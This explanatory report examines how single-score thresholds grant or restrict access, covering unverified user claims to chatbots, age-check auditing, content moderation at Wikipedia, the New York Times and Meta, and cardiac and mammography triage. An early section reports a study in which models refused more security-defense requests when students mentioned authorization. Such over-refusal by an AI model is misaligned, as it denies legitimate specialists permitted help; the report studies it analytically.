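A user can easily tell a language model, without proof, that they are a doctor or a security professional. Such claims affect models. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how strongly models internally represented a user as an expert. Mentioning a relevant profession gave higher scores than mentioning an unrelated one for nearly every profession tested.

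It is less clear whether the claim also changes what a model permits. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put harmless medical and safety questions to five models, asking each question with no introduction and again as a patient, a physician and a pharmacology researcher. Stating any of these identities made answers to the medical questions about 45% longer. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, self-described experts did not get fewer safety warnings. A model should answer all of these questions for anybody, so the experiment can't show whether a claim would unlock something a model normally withholds.

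In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found that claims of permission could backfire. They tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. The models may have learned to associate such statements with people trying to trick them.

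Part of this gap could arise because students explained themselves mainly when a request sounded suspicious. To test this, Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused requests without the claim, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This supports their explanation, but less strongly than it appears. Judging by the percentages, only about 140 requests contained a claim, so refusals fell from about 31 to 19. Some refused requests would also be answered on a second try by chance.

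Both findings are consistent with letting an unproven claim affect how a model answers without letting it unlock riskier behavior. If a claim unlocked more, everyone who wanted the unlock would make it, and it would stop distinguishing honest users from the rest. Refusing people because they explain themselves is no better, since it penalizes honest specialists for giving context. A model can reasonably use more technical language with someone who says they are a pharmacist, while basing decisions about access on evidence from outside the conversation.

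### Evidence that costs a faker more

In theory, the simplest defense is to stop relying on signals that are easy to fake. In the spam experiment, a link to malicious software was useful evidence because a spammer who removed it would defeat the purpose of the message. An age classifier could similarly rely less on what users say about their lives and more on things a teenager would find hard to change.

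In the earlier example of a feature worth $5, 10 minors faked their way in and the net result was −588. If better evidence raised everyone's cost of faking by $5, none of those minors would fake and the net gain would return to 402. If the new evidence also halved what each of the 600 adults gained from the unlock, the net gain would be 102, which is still far better than −588 but only about a quarter of what the company expected before anyone faked.

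Good evidence is therefore easy for an honest person to provide but hard for a faker to get. A passport meets this standard only for adults who have one. Established customers can easily show a long account history, but new customers don't have one. Evidence that takes years to build can also be bought cheaply, as Genesis and Roblox show.

### Random checks on people who look safe

A company can also keep using an easily faked signal and audit some of the people who benefit from it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, treat such an audit as an expected penalty for faking, equal to the chance of detection multiplied by what the faker would lose. Faking stops when this penalty is at least as large as the gain.

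In one example, a loan applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of their assets at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so getting caught leaves a faker 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender checks 5% of reports, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes the report. If it checks 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead. A 20% rate would be enough, since it makes the two costs equal.

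A minor can't honestly qualify as an adult, so the alternative to faking is going without the unlock. Suppose the unlock is worth $5 and faking costs $1, for a gain of $4. If the only penalty is losing the unlock before using it, the company has to check 80% of unlocked accounts to deter faking. If the faker also loses an account whose saved history is worth $15, getting caught forfeits $20 in total, so checking 20% is enough.

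The harsher penalty requires fewer checks but makes each mistake worse. If the penalty is losing the account, a 20% rate would mean checking 120 of the 600 unlocked adults. If 5% of adults fail the check by mistake, 6 of them would lose their accounts. If the penalty is losing only the adult features, an 80% rate would mean checking 480 adults, and 24 would lose those features by mistake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while someone concerned with everyone's welfare prefers milder penalties and more checks. They also show that welfare is highest when checks are just frequent enough to deter faking, because more checks than that only add false accusations.

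Whether or not they deter anyone, random checks also supply the known ages that a company needs to test its unlock threshold.

The airport in the example could combine random checks with a profile. If it picked 4 passengers by profile and 4 at random, someone the profile never flagged would have a 4% chance of being checked instead of 2%, while high scorers would still get extra attention. No attacker could get their risk below the chance of a random check.

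### Permissions that run out

A verified ChatGPT account stays exempt from age prediction, which makes it worth more to a buyer than if the exemption expired. If a permission costs $4, someone who values a year of it at $10 will buy it if it lasts forever, but not if it expires every month, because a year would then cost $48. Monthly expiry would also make honest adults take twelve checks a year instead of a single check.

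Roblox told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that people can get around its age checks by using someone else's account or swapping devices with a sibling. Roblox's *Beyond the Selfie* (2026) describes a system that compares accounts' behavior with their estimated ages every day. If an account verified as a young child's has the playing habits of a teenager or adult, its user may have to take another age check.

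The system's accuracy is a better reason to ask for another check than to impose an automatic penalty. Its high-confidence age estimates for adults agree with trained human reviewers more than 80% of the time, which could leave almost one in five in dispute. More than 99% of its high-confidence estimates stay in the same broad age band from one day to the next, but if 50 million accounts had such estimates, up to 500,000 could still change in a day. Acting on every change would be unworkable, so a product needs to wait for a lasting pattern, which someone who borrows an account only briefly may never produce.

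Repeating the face check works best against sold accounts if the new face has to match the first one. That requires keeping some record of the original face, which conflicts with the promises of image deletion that make people willing to take the check.

### Fewer tries and vaguer answers

Limits on repeated attempts make it harder to test a classifier. Roblox gives adults one chance to reset a mistaken face check, and parents one chance to correct a child's age. Adults can also use an ID.

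The step-up check in the earlier example let through 10% of minors and 95% of adults. If everyone got a second try and the results were independent, the share of minors who pass would rise to 19%, while the share of adults who fail would drop from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 400. But the software tends to repeat its mistakes on the same face, so an honest person it misjudges needs a different kind of check more than another attempt.

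A limit on each account also doesn't stop a person with several accounts, or a group like the one in Carnival Booth. Enforcing the limit across accounts requires identifying the person behind them, which reduces users' privacy.

A refusal can also reveal less about its cause. A product might tell an adult that they are in the teen version and explain how to appeal, without saying which signals put them there or how close they were to the threshold. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that when language models gave their own refusals, 70% of the reasons were ethical and 23% of the refusals gave no reason. An ethical explanation can tell users what kind of request is not allowed without revealing how a classifier scored them.

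However, people in the user study from *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) rated direct refusals well below full answers. On one measure, adding an explanation closed about a sixth of that gap, while giving partial help closed about three-fifths. When part of the answer is safe, partial help may be a better way to limit what the system reveals than a bare refusal.

Vague explanations of an age classifier's decisions do the most harm when the decision is wrong. An adult who doesn't know why the system classified them as 16 can't correct the mistake, and may have to hand over an ID to get adult features. Vagueness also does little to keep people who pose as adults from learning that they succeeded, because they can see which features they have.

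## Content moderation, where one score approves and removes posts

Social networks and news sites were using one score to approve some posts and remove others well before chatbots used scores in a similar way. The site usually publishes low-scoring posts automatically, removes high-scoring ones and sends the rest to human moderators. Suppose a site gets 10,000 posts a day, publishes the 8,500 that score below 10% and removes the 300 that score above 90%. Its moderators then have 1,200 to read. If they can read only 600, the site has to move a threshold or let posts wait.

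The site also has to decide whether to publish a doubtful post before or after someone reviews it. A newspaper can hold back a doubtful comment until someone has read it, so a low score lets a comment appear without that wait. Wikipedia normally publishes an edit at once and relies on volunteers to undo the bad ones, so a low score there only makes it less likely that anyone will check the edit.

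### What a flag does to a Wikipedia edit

ORES, a machine-learning service for Wikipedia, estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. On some language editions, bots undo edits that score above a high threshold. The RCFilters tool also shows volunteers the scores as colored marks beside recent edits. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging", while green marks help editors find edits that are very likely good.

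In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) measured how these flags affect people's decisions on 23 language editions. An edit that scores just below a threshold should be about as good as one that scores just above it, but only the second gets the flag. They compared edits within 0.03 of each threshold and adjusted for the general rise in reverts as scores increase, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is probably an effect of the flag.

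On English Wikipedia, the chance of a revert jumped from about 6% to 17% at the yellow threshold, from 25% to 47% at the orange one and from 73% to 80% at the red one. A volunteer who sees the flag is therefore not giving an independent second opinion. A company that counts human review as a separate check on its classifier should find out whether reviewers can see the score.

The flags also changed how volunteers treated different editors. Wikipedia lets people edit without an account, and volunteers tend to be suspicious of anyone who edits this way.

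| Chance of a revert | Just below yellow | Just above yellow | Just below orange | Just above orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered editors | 13.5% | 19.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered editors | 4.6% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 8.9 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 5.7 |

Volunteers mostly left registered editors' unflagged doubtful edits alone, but they treated registered and unregistered editors much more alike once an edit was flagged. At the red threshold, flagging instead had a slightly stronger effect on unregistered editors, but the reverting bots make that result less reliable.

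If the extra reverts were right, about 10 in every 100 registered editors' edits just below the yellow threshold stayed up when they should have been removed. If they were wrong, the flag caused about 10 unjustified reverts in every 100 edits just above it. To check whether reverts were justified, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how often a third editor later undid them. For unregistered editors, that share fell from 3.1% to 2.8% at the orange threshold and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the red one. This is mild evidence that reverts of flagged edits were no less fair, though a third editor won't notice every bad revert.

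Yellow flags narrowed the gap in the previous comparison, but they widened the gap between registered editors with and without a user page. A flag raised the chance of a revert from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without a user page, who are usually newcomers, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with a user page. The study didn't cover green marks, so it doesn't show whether volunteers overlook damage in edits marked as good.

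### Bulk approval at the New York Times

Before 2017, the New York Times had people read about 11,000 comments a day and allowed comments on only a tenth of its articles, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation*. In June 2017 it introduced Moderator, a tool based on Perspective, a service that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Jigsaw, a technology group owned by Google's parent company, developed Perspective. CNN (2017) reported that the newspaper opened comments on about 25% of articles and hoped to reach 80% by the end of the year.

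The Moderator tool combined a comment's potential for obscenity, its toxicity and its likelihood of rejection into a "summary score". The New York Times (2017) explained that a moderator could look at the comments that scored between 0 and 20% and approve them all at once instead of reading them one by one. The newspaper planned to automate approving the safest comments once it had more confidence in the score. The tool displayed comments as dots on a chart. Bassey Etim, the community editor, told Poynter (2017) that his team now prioritized comments by how likely they were to be approved.

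Digital Trends reported at the time that Moderator was approving around 20% of comments. That alone would not have been enough to handle the expansion. If comments had grown in proportion to the number of open articles, they would have risen from 11,000 to 27,500 a day, and people would still have had to read 22,000, twice as many as before. The newspaper also needed faster human decisions, a higher approval threshold or newly opened articles that attracted few comments.

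Perspective's mistakes also affected some people more than others. Fortune (2017) reported that the technology site Engadget had found that the phrase "I am a gay black woman" got a toxicity score of 87%. One phrase can't establish an error rate, and this was a test of Perspective, not of the newspaper's version. But in a bulk-approval system, a harmless comment with such a score would miss bulk approval, even if a moderator eventually published it.

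Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run until December 31, 2026, and that the company won't help customers move to another tool. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone product of this kind. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for researchers, who had come to use the scores as a measuring instrument. Anyone who moves to a new classifier will have to choose thresholds again, because a score of 20% from one model may not mean the same as 20% from another.

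### Meta raises its removal threshold

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its filters would need much higher confidence to remove a post. The filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, and Meta would rely more on users' reports for milder ones. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation Policies* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling this a tradeoff. "We're going to catch less bad stuff," he said, but Meta would also remove fewer innocent people's posts. For teenagers, Meta continued to hide some milder content, such as bullying, without waiting for a report.

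Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that 10% to 20% of those removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March, it had halved mistakes in the United States, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By August, the reduction was more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

A fall in the number of mistakes doesn't have to mean that decisions became more accurate. Meta removed 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If 15% of removals had been wrong in both periods, the mistakes would have fallen from 1.1 million to 0.5 million, but correct removals would also have fallen from 6.3 million to 2.9 million. (Meta measured the halving only in the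 United States, so this is just an illustration.)

Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure of accuracy. Meta first published worldwide figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the averages were about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If these figures are comparable with the December 2024 estimate, precision has improved somewhat, but roughly one removal in eleven or twelve is still a mistake.

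Meta measures harmful content that stays up by its prevalence, the estimated share of all views that went to violating posts. The estimate comes from samples of content that reviewers label. Prevalence changed little in most categories after January 2025. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content there rose the most.

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
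|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and its work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured share has roughly tripled, but we can't attribute the whole increase to the higher threshold, because the way reviewers label the samples also changed. Part of the increase seems to result from efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta said that prevalence also rose in the second quarter of 2025 because of changes it had made to reduce mistakes, and that it then took steps to limit the increase.

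Meta also began using large language models to remove posts from its review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rules. This gives moderators more time for harder cases, but the confidence cutoff is an unlock threshold because nobody then reviews the cleared posts. Meta's announcement does not include an error rate for these posts.

### When the poster's status matters more than the score

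For some users, Meta added a step between the classifier's result and any removal. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, described this step in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022. Cross-check was meant to prevent mistaken removals, and it had two routes.

| | Early Response Secondary Review | General Secondary Review |
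|---|---|---|
| Which flagged posts qualify | Any post from a user on Meta's lists | Posts that an algorithm ranks highly, whoever wrote them |
| Human review before removal | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
| If nobody reviews the post | It stays up | Meta applies its original decision after two to four days |
| Flagged posts found acceptable | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 70% to 80% |

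The lists included government officials, news organizations, celebrities and business partners. A listed user's post could go through up to five reviews, and it stayed up until the last one. Decisions took more than five days on average and about 12 days for users in the United States. The longest took 222 days. A soccer star with more than 100 million followers posted intimate images of another person without consent, and the video drew 56 million views before Meta removed it. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog.

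These delays matter because posts get most of their views soon after they go up. When 30% of flagged posts turned out to be acceptable, the other 70% broke the rules and stayed up during the days when they were likely to be seen most.

The Board agreed that Meta needed some protection against mistakes, since it made 100 million enforcement attempts a day and even 99% accuracy would mean a million daily errors. But the Board found that cross-check seemed designed more to serve business interests than to protect the journalists and activists Meta mentioned when explaining it. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the content reviewed through the lists. Posts on the general route could time out before anyone read them, so Meta was probably removing many acceptable posts from ordinary users.

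The general route shows that Meta could choose posts for extra review mainly by their content and by how likely the original decision was to be wrong. Its algorithm also considered who had posted, but only as one factor among several. A list can still be useful, for example to protect a war reporter whose footage a classifier keeps mistaking for propaganda. The Board accepted lists for this purpose, but wanted Meta to treat business partners separately, remove repeat offenders from the lists, and hide severe violations immediately while reviewers decide.

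Meta agreed to separate public-interest users from business partners where possible. It refused to let people apply to join the lists, partly because it expected some to try to game the system, and it wouldn't tell users they were listed. In 2024 it renamed the list-based route Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

The Board also found no evidence that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta relied mainly on the overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that reviewers decided to keep. A reviewer who kept every flagged post would have had an overturn rate of 100%, even if some of those posts broke the rules.

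### Why complaints push thresholds one way

As with age prediction, a site that relies on appeals to find its mistakes will learn almost entirely about false restrictions, because people who are wrongly unlocked don't complain.

This is a version of the "selective labels" problem, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with bail decisions. We find out whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them. Because the judge chooses whom to release, the observed cases aren't a random sample. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the same problem occurs wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

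Appeals provide no outcomes for the posts a site approved, whereas in the bail example the missing outcomes were those of the people the judge restricted. Suppose a site classifies 1,000 posts, 100 of them harmful, with the same error rates as the age classifier in the earlier example. It removes 88 harmful posts and 45 harmless ones, and publishes 12 harmful ones. The users who wrote the 45 harmless posts all appeal and win, and nobody complains about the 12. The site's operator sees only the 45 wrongful removals and raises the restriction threshold so that the system removes fewer posts. When the number of appeals falls, the operator raises the threshold again.

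| | At first | After one change | After two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed, leading to appeals | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| Harmful posts published, with no complaint | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| Share of removals that were correct | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Total harm, if publishing a harmful post is five times as bad as removing a harmless one | 105 | 170 | 305 |

Each change reduces appeals and improves precision, while total harm nearly triples. The operator could report every visible number honestly and still believe the site was getting better. The first change keeps up 25 harmless posts that would have been removed but lets through 18 more harmful ones, so it would be right only if publishing a harmful post were less than about 1.4 times as bad as removing a harmless one.

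A newspaper story about one dreadful post that stayed up may also pressure a site into removing far too much for months. But the operator can infer little from that one post about how many others the classifier missed.

Appeals aren't an accurate count of false restrictions either, because some people don't know they can appeal and others leave instead. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite earlier research finding that newcomers are less likely to keep contributing after a sanction, so a count based on appeals will probably understate the mistakes made against them.

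Selective labels can also affect the classifier's training. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a platform where people review only the posts that an algorithm passes on to them. The reviewers' decisions help train the classifier, but it gets no human labels for the other posts. If the algorithm wrongly classifies a new kind of abuse as harmless with high confidence, nobody reviews it and the mistake can continue. ORES had a related weakness, because its training data included edits by established editors that its developers assumed were not damaging.

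### Auditing posts that nobody complained about

The most direct remedy is to have people review a random sample of approved posts. The purpose here is to measure the errors, though the same reviews can also discourage people from faking a low score. Meta's prevalence estimate is an audit of this kind, which is why we know anything about what its higher threshold let through. The estimate also counts views, so a harmful post adds more to it when more people see the post.

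A small audit can easily miss the harmful posts that were published. In the example, 12 of the 867 published posts (1.4%) were harmful. On a large site with the same rate, an audit of 50 published posts would have an even chance of finding no harmful ones. An audit would need to be much larger to find rarer errors.

| Harmful share of approved posts | Chance that 100 audits find none | Chance that 1,000 audits find none | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
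|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 25% | Almost zero | About 215 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | About 30,000 |

If a team audits 100 approved posts and finds no errors, the error rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a site that approves 10 million posts a day would let through 10,000 harmful ones. Measuring the rate takes far more audits than finding one example, as was also true of the age classifier's unlock threshold.

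When a company observes only some outcomes, its data are compatible with a range of possible risks. *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes using a limited number of checks where each one narrows that range most for its cost. Suppose 9 of the 12 harmful posts are among the 167 published posts with the highest scores. Auditing 100 posts from that group would find about 5 harmful ones on average, while auditing 100 from all 867 published posts would find between 1 and 2. The team would then have to weight the results, because the high-scoring group isn't typical of all published posts. It should also keep auditing some posts with very low scores, since a skilled faker's posts would be there.

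An audit also depends on accurate labels. Meta reported a rise in nudity on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025, but explained that it had improved its measurements and that views of such content hadn't increased. A company can separate changes in measurement from changes in what users see by having reviewers relabel some old posts whenever the labeling instructions change. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that AI would help measure prevalence in later reports. This could make much larger audits affordable, but if the auditing model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, it will approve the same harmful posts. People would still need to check a random sample of its decisions.

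Reports from other users take less effort to collect. The Coral Project, which made comment software for news sites, used Perspective's scores to hold toxic comments for a moderator but still let readers report any published comment. Unlike a post's author, a reader hurt by the post has a reason to complain. But reports come only from people who see a post and object to it. Members of a private group devoted to harassment may never report one another, and people can also organize to report acceptable posts they dislike. Reports are even less useful in a chatbot conversation, where there is usually no third person to notice that a minor has received adult material.

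### Counting both errors for each group

Overall error rates can conceal opposite mistakes about different people. The next table divides the same 1,000 posts between new and established users.

| | New users | Established users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 200 | 700 | 900 |
| Harmless posts removed | 30 (15%) | 15 (2%) | 45 (5%) |
| Harmful posts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmful posts published | 3 (5%) | 9 (23%) | 12 (12%) |
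| Harmful share of published posts | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The site is too strict with new users and too lenient with established ones. Raising the threshold for everyone would spare some new users but let through even more harmful posts by established users. The site would do better to set different thresholds for the two groups or have people review more of the established users' posts.

The classifier misses a much smaller share of new users' harmful posts, but new users write harmful posts more often, so their published posts are slightly more likely to be harmful (1.7% against 1.3%). An audit of published posts alone would therefore make the classifier look more lenient toward new users. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the general point that comparing groups only among accepted cases is a flawed way to measure unfairness when the measure depends on the true outcomes.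 The site has to audit removed posts as well as published ones to calculate the 5% and 23% miss rates.

Small groups also need their own audits. If a group writes 1% of a site's posts, a random audit of 1,000 posts will include only about 10 of theirs. Even if the classifier wrongly approved one in ten of the group's published posts, the audit would have about a 35% chance of finding none of them.

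## Medical triage, where one score shortens care for some and intensifies it for others

In medical triage, a low score unlocks an earlier discharge or a shorter examination, and a high score brings more care. A false unlock leaves a sick person untreated, and a false restriction puts a healthy person through unnecessary tests or treatment. Medicine has measured both kinds of error unusually well because a hospital can often find out what happened to the patients it sent home, whereas a social network rarely learns that a post it published was harmful.

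### One blood test, three groups of patients

Each year more than 15 million people worldwide go to an emergency department with symptoms that suggest a heart attack, according to *Implementation of the ESC 0 h/1 h high-sensitivity troponin algorithm* (Rubini Gimenez, Boeddinghaus and colleagues, 2023). Damaged heart muscle releases proteins called troponins into the blood. For patients whose electrocardiogram doesn't clearly show a heart attack, the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) recommends measuring troponin on arrival and again an hour later.

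The cut-offs differ between manufacturers' tests. *2023 ESC Guidelines for the management of acute coronary syndromes* (Byrne, Rossello and colleagues, 2023) gives these cut-offs for Roche's troponin T test, in nanograms per liter.

| Zone | Rule |
|---|---|
| Rule out | First reading below 5, if the pain began more than 3 hours earlier; or below 12, with a change of less than 3 in the next hour |
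| Observe | Everyone else |
| Rule in | First reading of 52 or more; or a change of 5 or more in the next hour |

A patient whose readings are 8 and then 9 probably isn't having a heart attack. One whose reading rises from 8 to 14 needs urgent care, and one whose reading stays at 30 goes into observation. The protocol typically rules out a heart attack in about 60% of patients, rules one in for 15%, and leaves 25% for observation.

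*Association of accompanying dyspnoea with diagnosis and outcome of patients presenting with acute chest discomfort* reports how the protocol performed in 2,286 patients who were also short of breath. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of heart attacks.

| | Ruled out | Observed | Ruled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,276 (56%) | 582 (26%) | 428 (19%) |
| Heart attacks | 3 | 105 | 340 |
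| Share with a heart attack | 0.2% | 18% | 79% |

The protocol missed about 3 heart attacks in 448, while about one in five of the patients it ruled in were not having one.

### Why the two ends meet different standards

A patient whose heart attack is missed may go home without treatment, while a patient wrongly ruled in stays under the care of doctors who can correct the mistake. Patients wrongly ruled in usually need hospital care anyway. Rubini Gimenez and colleagues report that most of them had another life-threatening condition, such as inflammation of the heart muscle.

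Researchers write this difference into their study plans. *Clinical performance of the next generation Elecsys Troponin T high-sensitivity Gen 6 assay in acute coronary syndrome* describes a study of Roche's newer test. The rule-out cut-offs pass only if at least 98% of the patients they clear are free of a heart attack, even at the low end of the margin of error. The rule-in cut-offs are exploratory.

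The share of cleared patients who are healthy is not a sufficient standard. In one pooled analysis, heart attack rates among tested patients ranged from 2% to 32% across hospitals. At 2%, a hospital that sent everyone home would be right 98% of the time. If 20 of 1,000 patients were having heart attacks and a test cleared 9 of them along with 900 healthy people, about 99% of the patients it cleared would be healthy, but it would miss almost half the heart attacks. The ESC guideline therefore also reports sensitivity, the share of heart attacks that the protocol catches, and puts both figures above 99%.

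An average can also hide a riskier group, as when a 1% cap on unlocked accounts let in accounts at 3.8%. In *Diagnostic validation of a novel high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T assay*, the newer Roche test missed 4 heart attacks among the 769 patients it ruled out, or 0.5%. One was among the 316 patients cleared by a single very low reading, and three were among the 453 cleared by two readings. The miss rate looks about twice as high in the second group, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

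### After the patients go home

Some harm appears only after the visit. *Sex and race differences in the performance of the European Society of Cardiology 0/1-h algorithm with high-sensitivity troponin T* followed 821 ruled-out patients for 30 days. Nine had a heart attack or died of heart disease during the first visit, and the total rose to 13 by day 30. The protocol was right about 98.9% of the women it cleared and 97.9% of the men, slightly below the usual 99% standard. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.2% above because they also include deaths and later heart attacks.

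*High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction*, which discusses the pooled analysis, reports that serious events occurred within a year in 0.8% of ruled-out patients, 8.1% of observed patients in the middle zone and 10% of those ruled in. A hospital that treated observed patients as probably fine would neglect people who were almost as likely to have a serious event as those it rushed to treatment.

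Observed patients usually get a third troponin measurement at three hours and an ultrasound scan of the heart. Doctors also use their own judgment, which seems to help. In *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone*, doctors discharged 465 of 961 observed patients and admitted the other 496. The published percentages imply that about 2.4% of the discharged patients died within a year, compared with 7.7% of those admitted. However, 11 of the 49 patients who died had been discharged.

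### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could be used to choose which scans needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

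The AI system, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two. The system also highlighted suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. The developers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of scans the top score, but in the trial only 7.2% got it.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are those that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

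| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Healthy women recalled for more tests | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The trial's main test, set in advance, was whether the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers than the standard group. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its safety standard, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

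The AI's benefit looks larger when measured by cancers found at screening than by cancers that appeared afterward. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment.

Radiologists in the AI group saw the score and the highlighted suspicious areas, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the number of readers and how much came from the highlighting.

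### What a low score can hide

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' earlier safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, counted the cancers radiologists found at each score.

| AI score | Scans | Readers | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
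| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The six cancers in the first group are only the ones that a single radiologist found, knowing the score was low. The table doesn't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, so it doesn't show that the first group can go unread.

In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of past scans, leaving scans with scores of 1 to 5 unread would have removed 54% of the work. Those scans contained only 15 of the 949 cancers that screening had found (1.6%), but 74 of the 305 interval cancers (24%). Radiologists hadn't found those 74 either, and some may not have been visible yet, so leaving the scans unread wouldn't necessarily have caused them to be missed. Still, the share of cancers with low scores was about fifteen times as high among interval cancers, so a company that looked only at cancers found by screening would overestimate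 how reassuring a low score is.

A better model may not fix this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to more of the screen-detected cancers, which people were already finding (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

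### A "normal" tag and an alarm in Germany

The German PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Its AI system, Vara, tagged 56.7% of scans as normal and raised an alert on 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of those alerted scans harmless, the software highlighted the suspicious area and prompted them to look again. Two radiologists still read every scan, including those tagged as normal.

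In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among scans the AI had tagged as normal.

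PRAIM wasn't strictly dual gating, because Vara's product used separate models for the normal tag and the alert. The normal-tag model was trained to miss as few cancers as possible, and the alert model to raise few false alarms. The developers could therefore improve one model without changing the other.

The main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the normal scans in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult scans. This switching put more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan and reweighted the data to correct for it.

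| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and reversed the difference in recalls. It was reasonable and held up in several checks, including one with no real AI support, where the analysis correctly showed almost no effect. But these results depend on the statistical model in a way that MASAI's random assignment avoids.

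Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if nobody had read the normal scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. These figures account for the 20 cancers radiologists would have missed, but the study followed women for as little as 200 days, too short a time to count most interval cancers.

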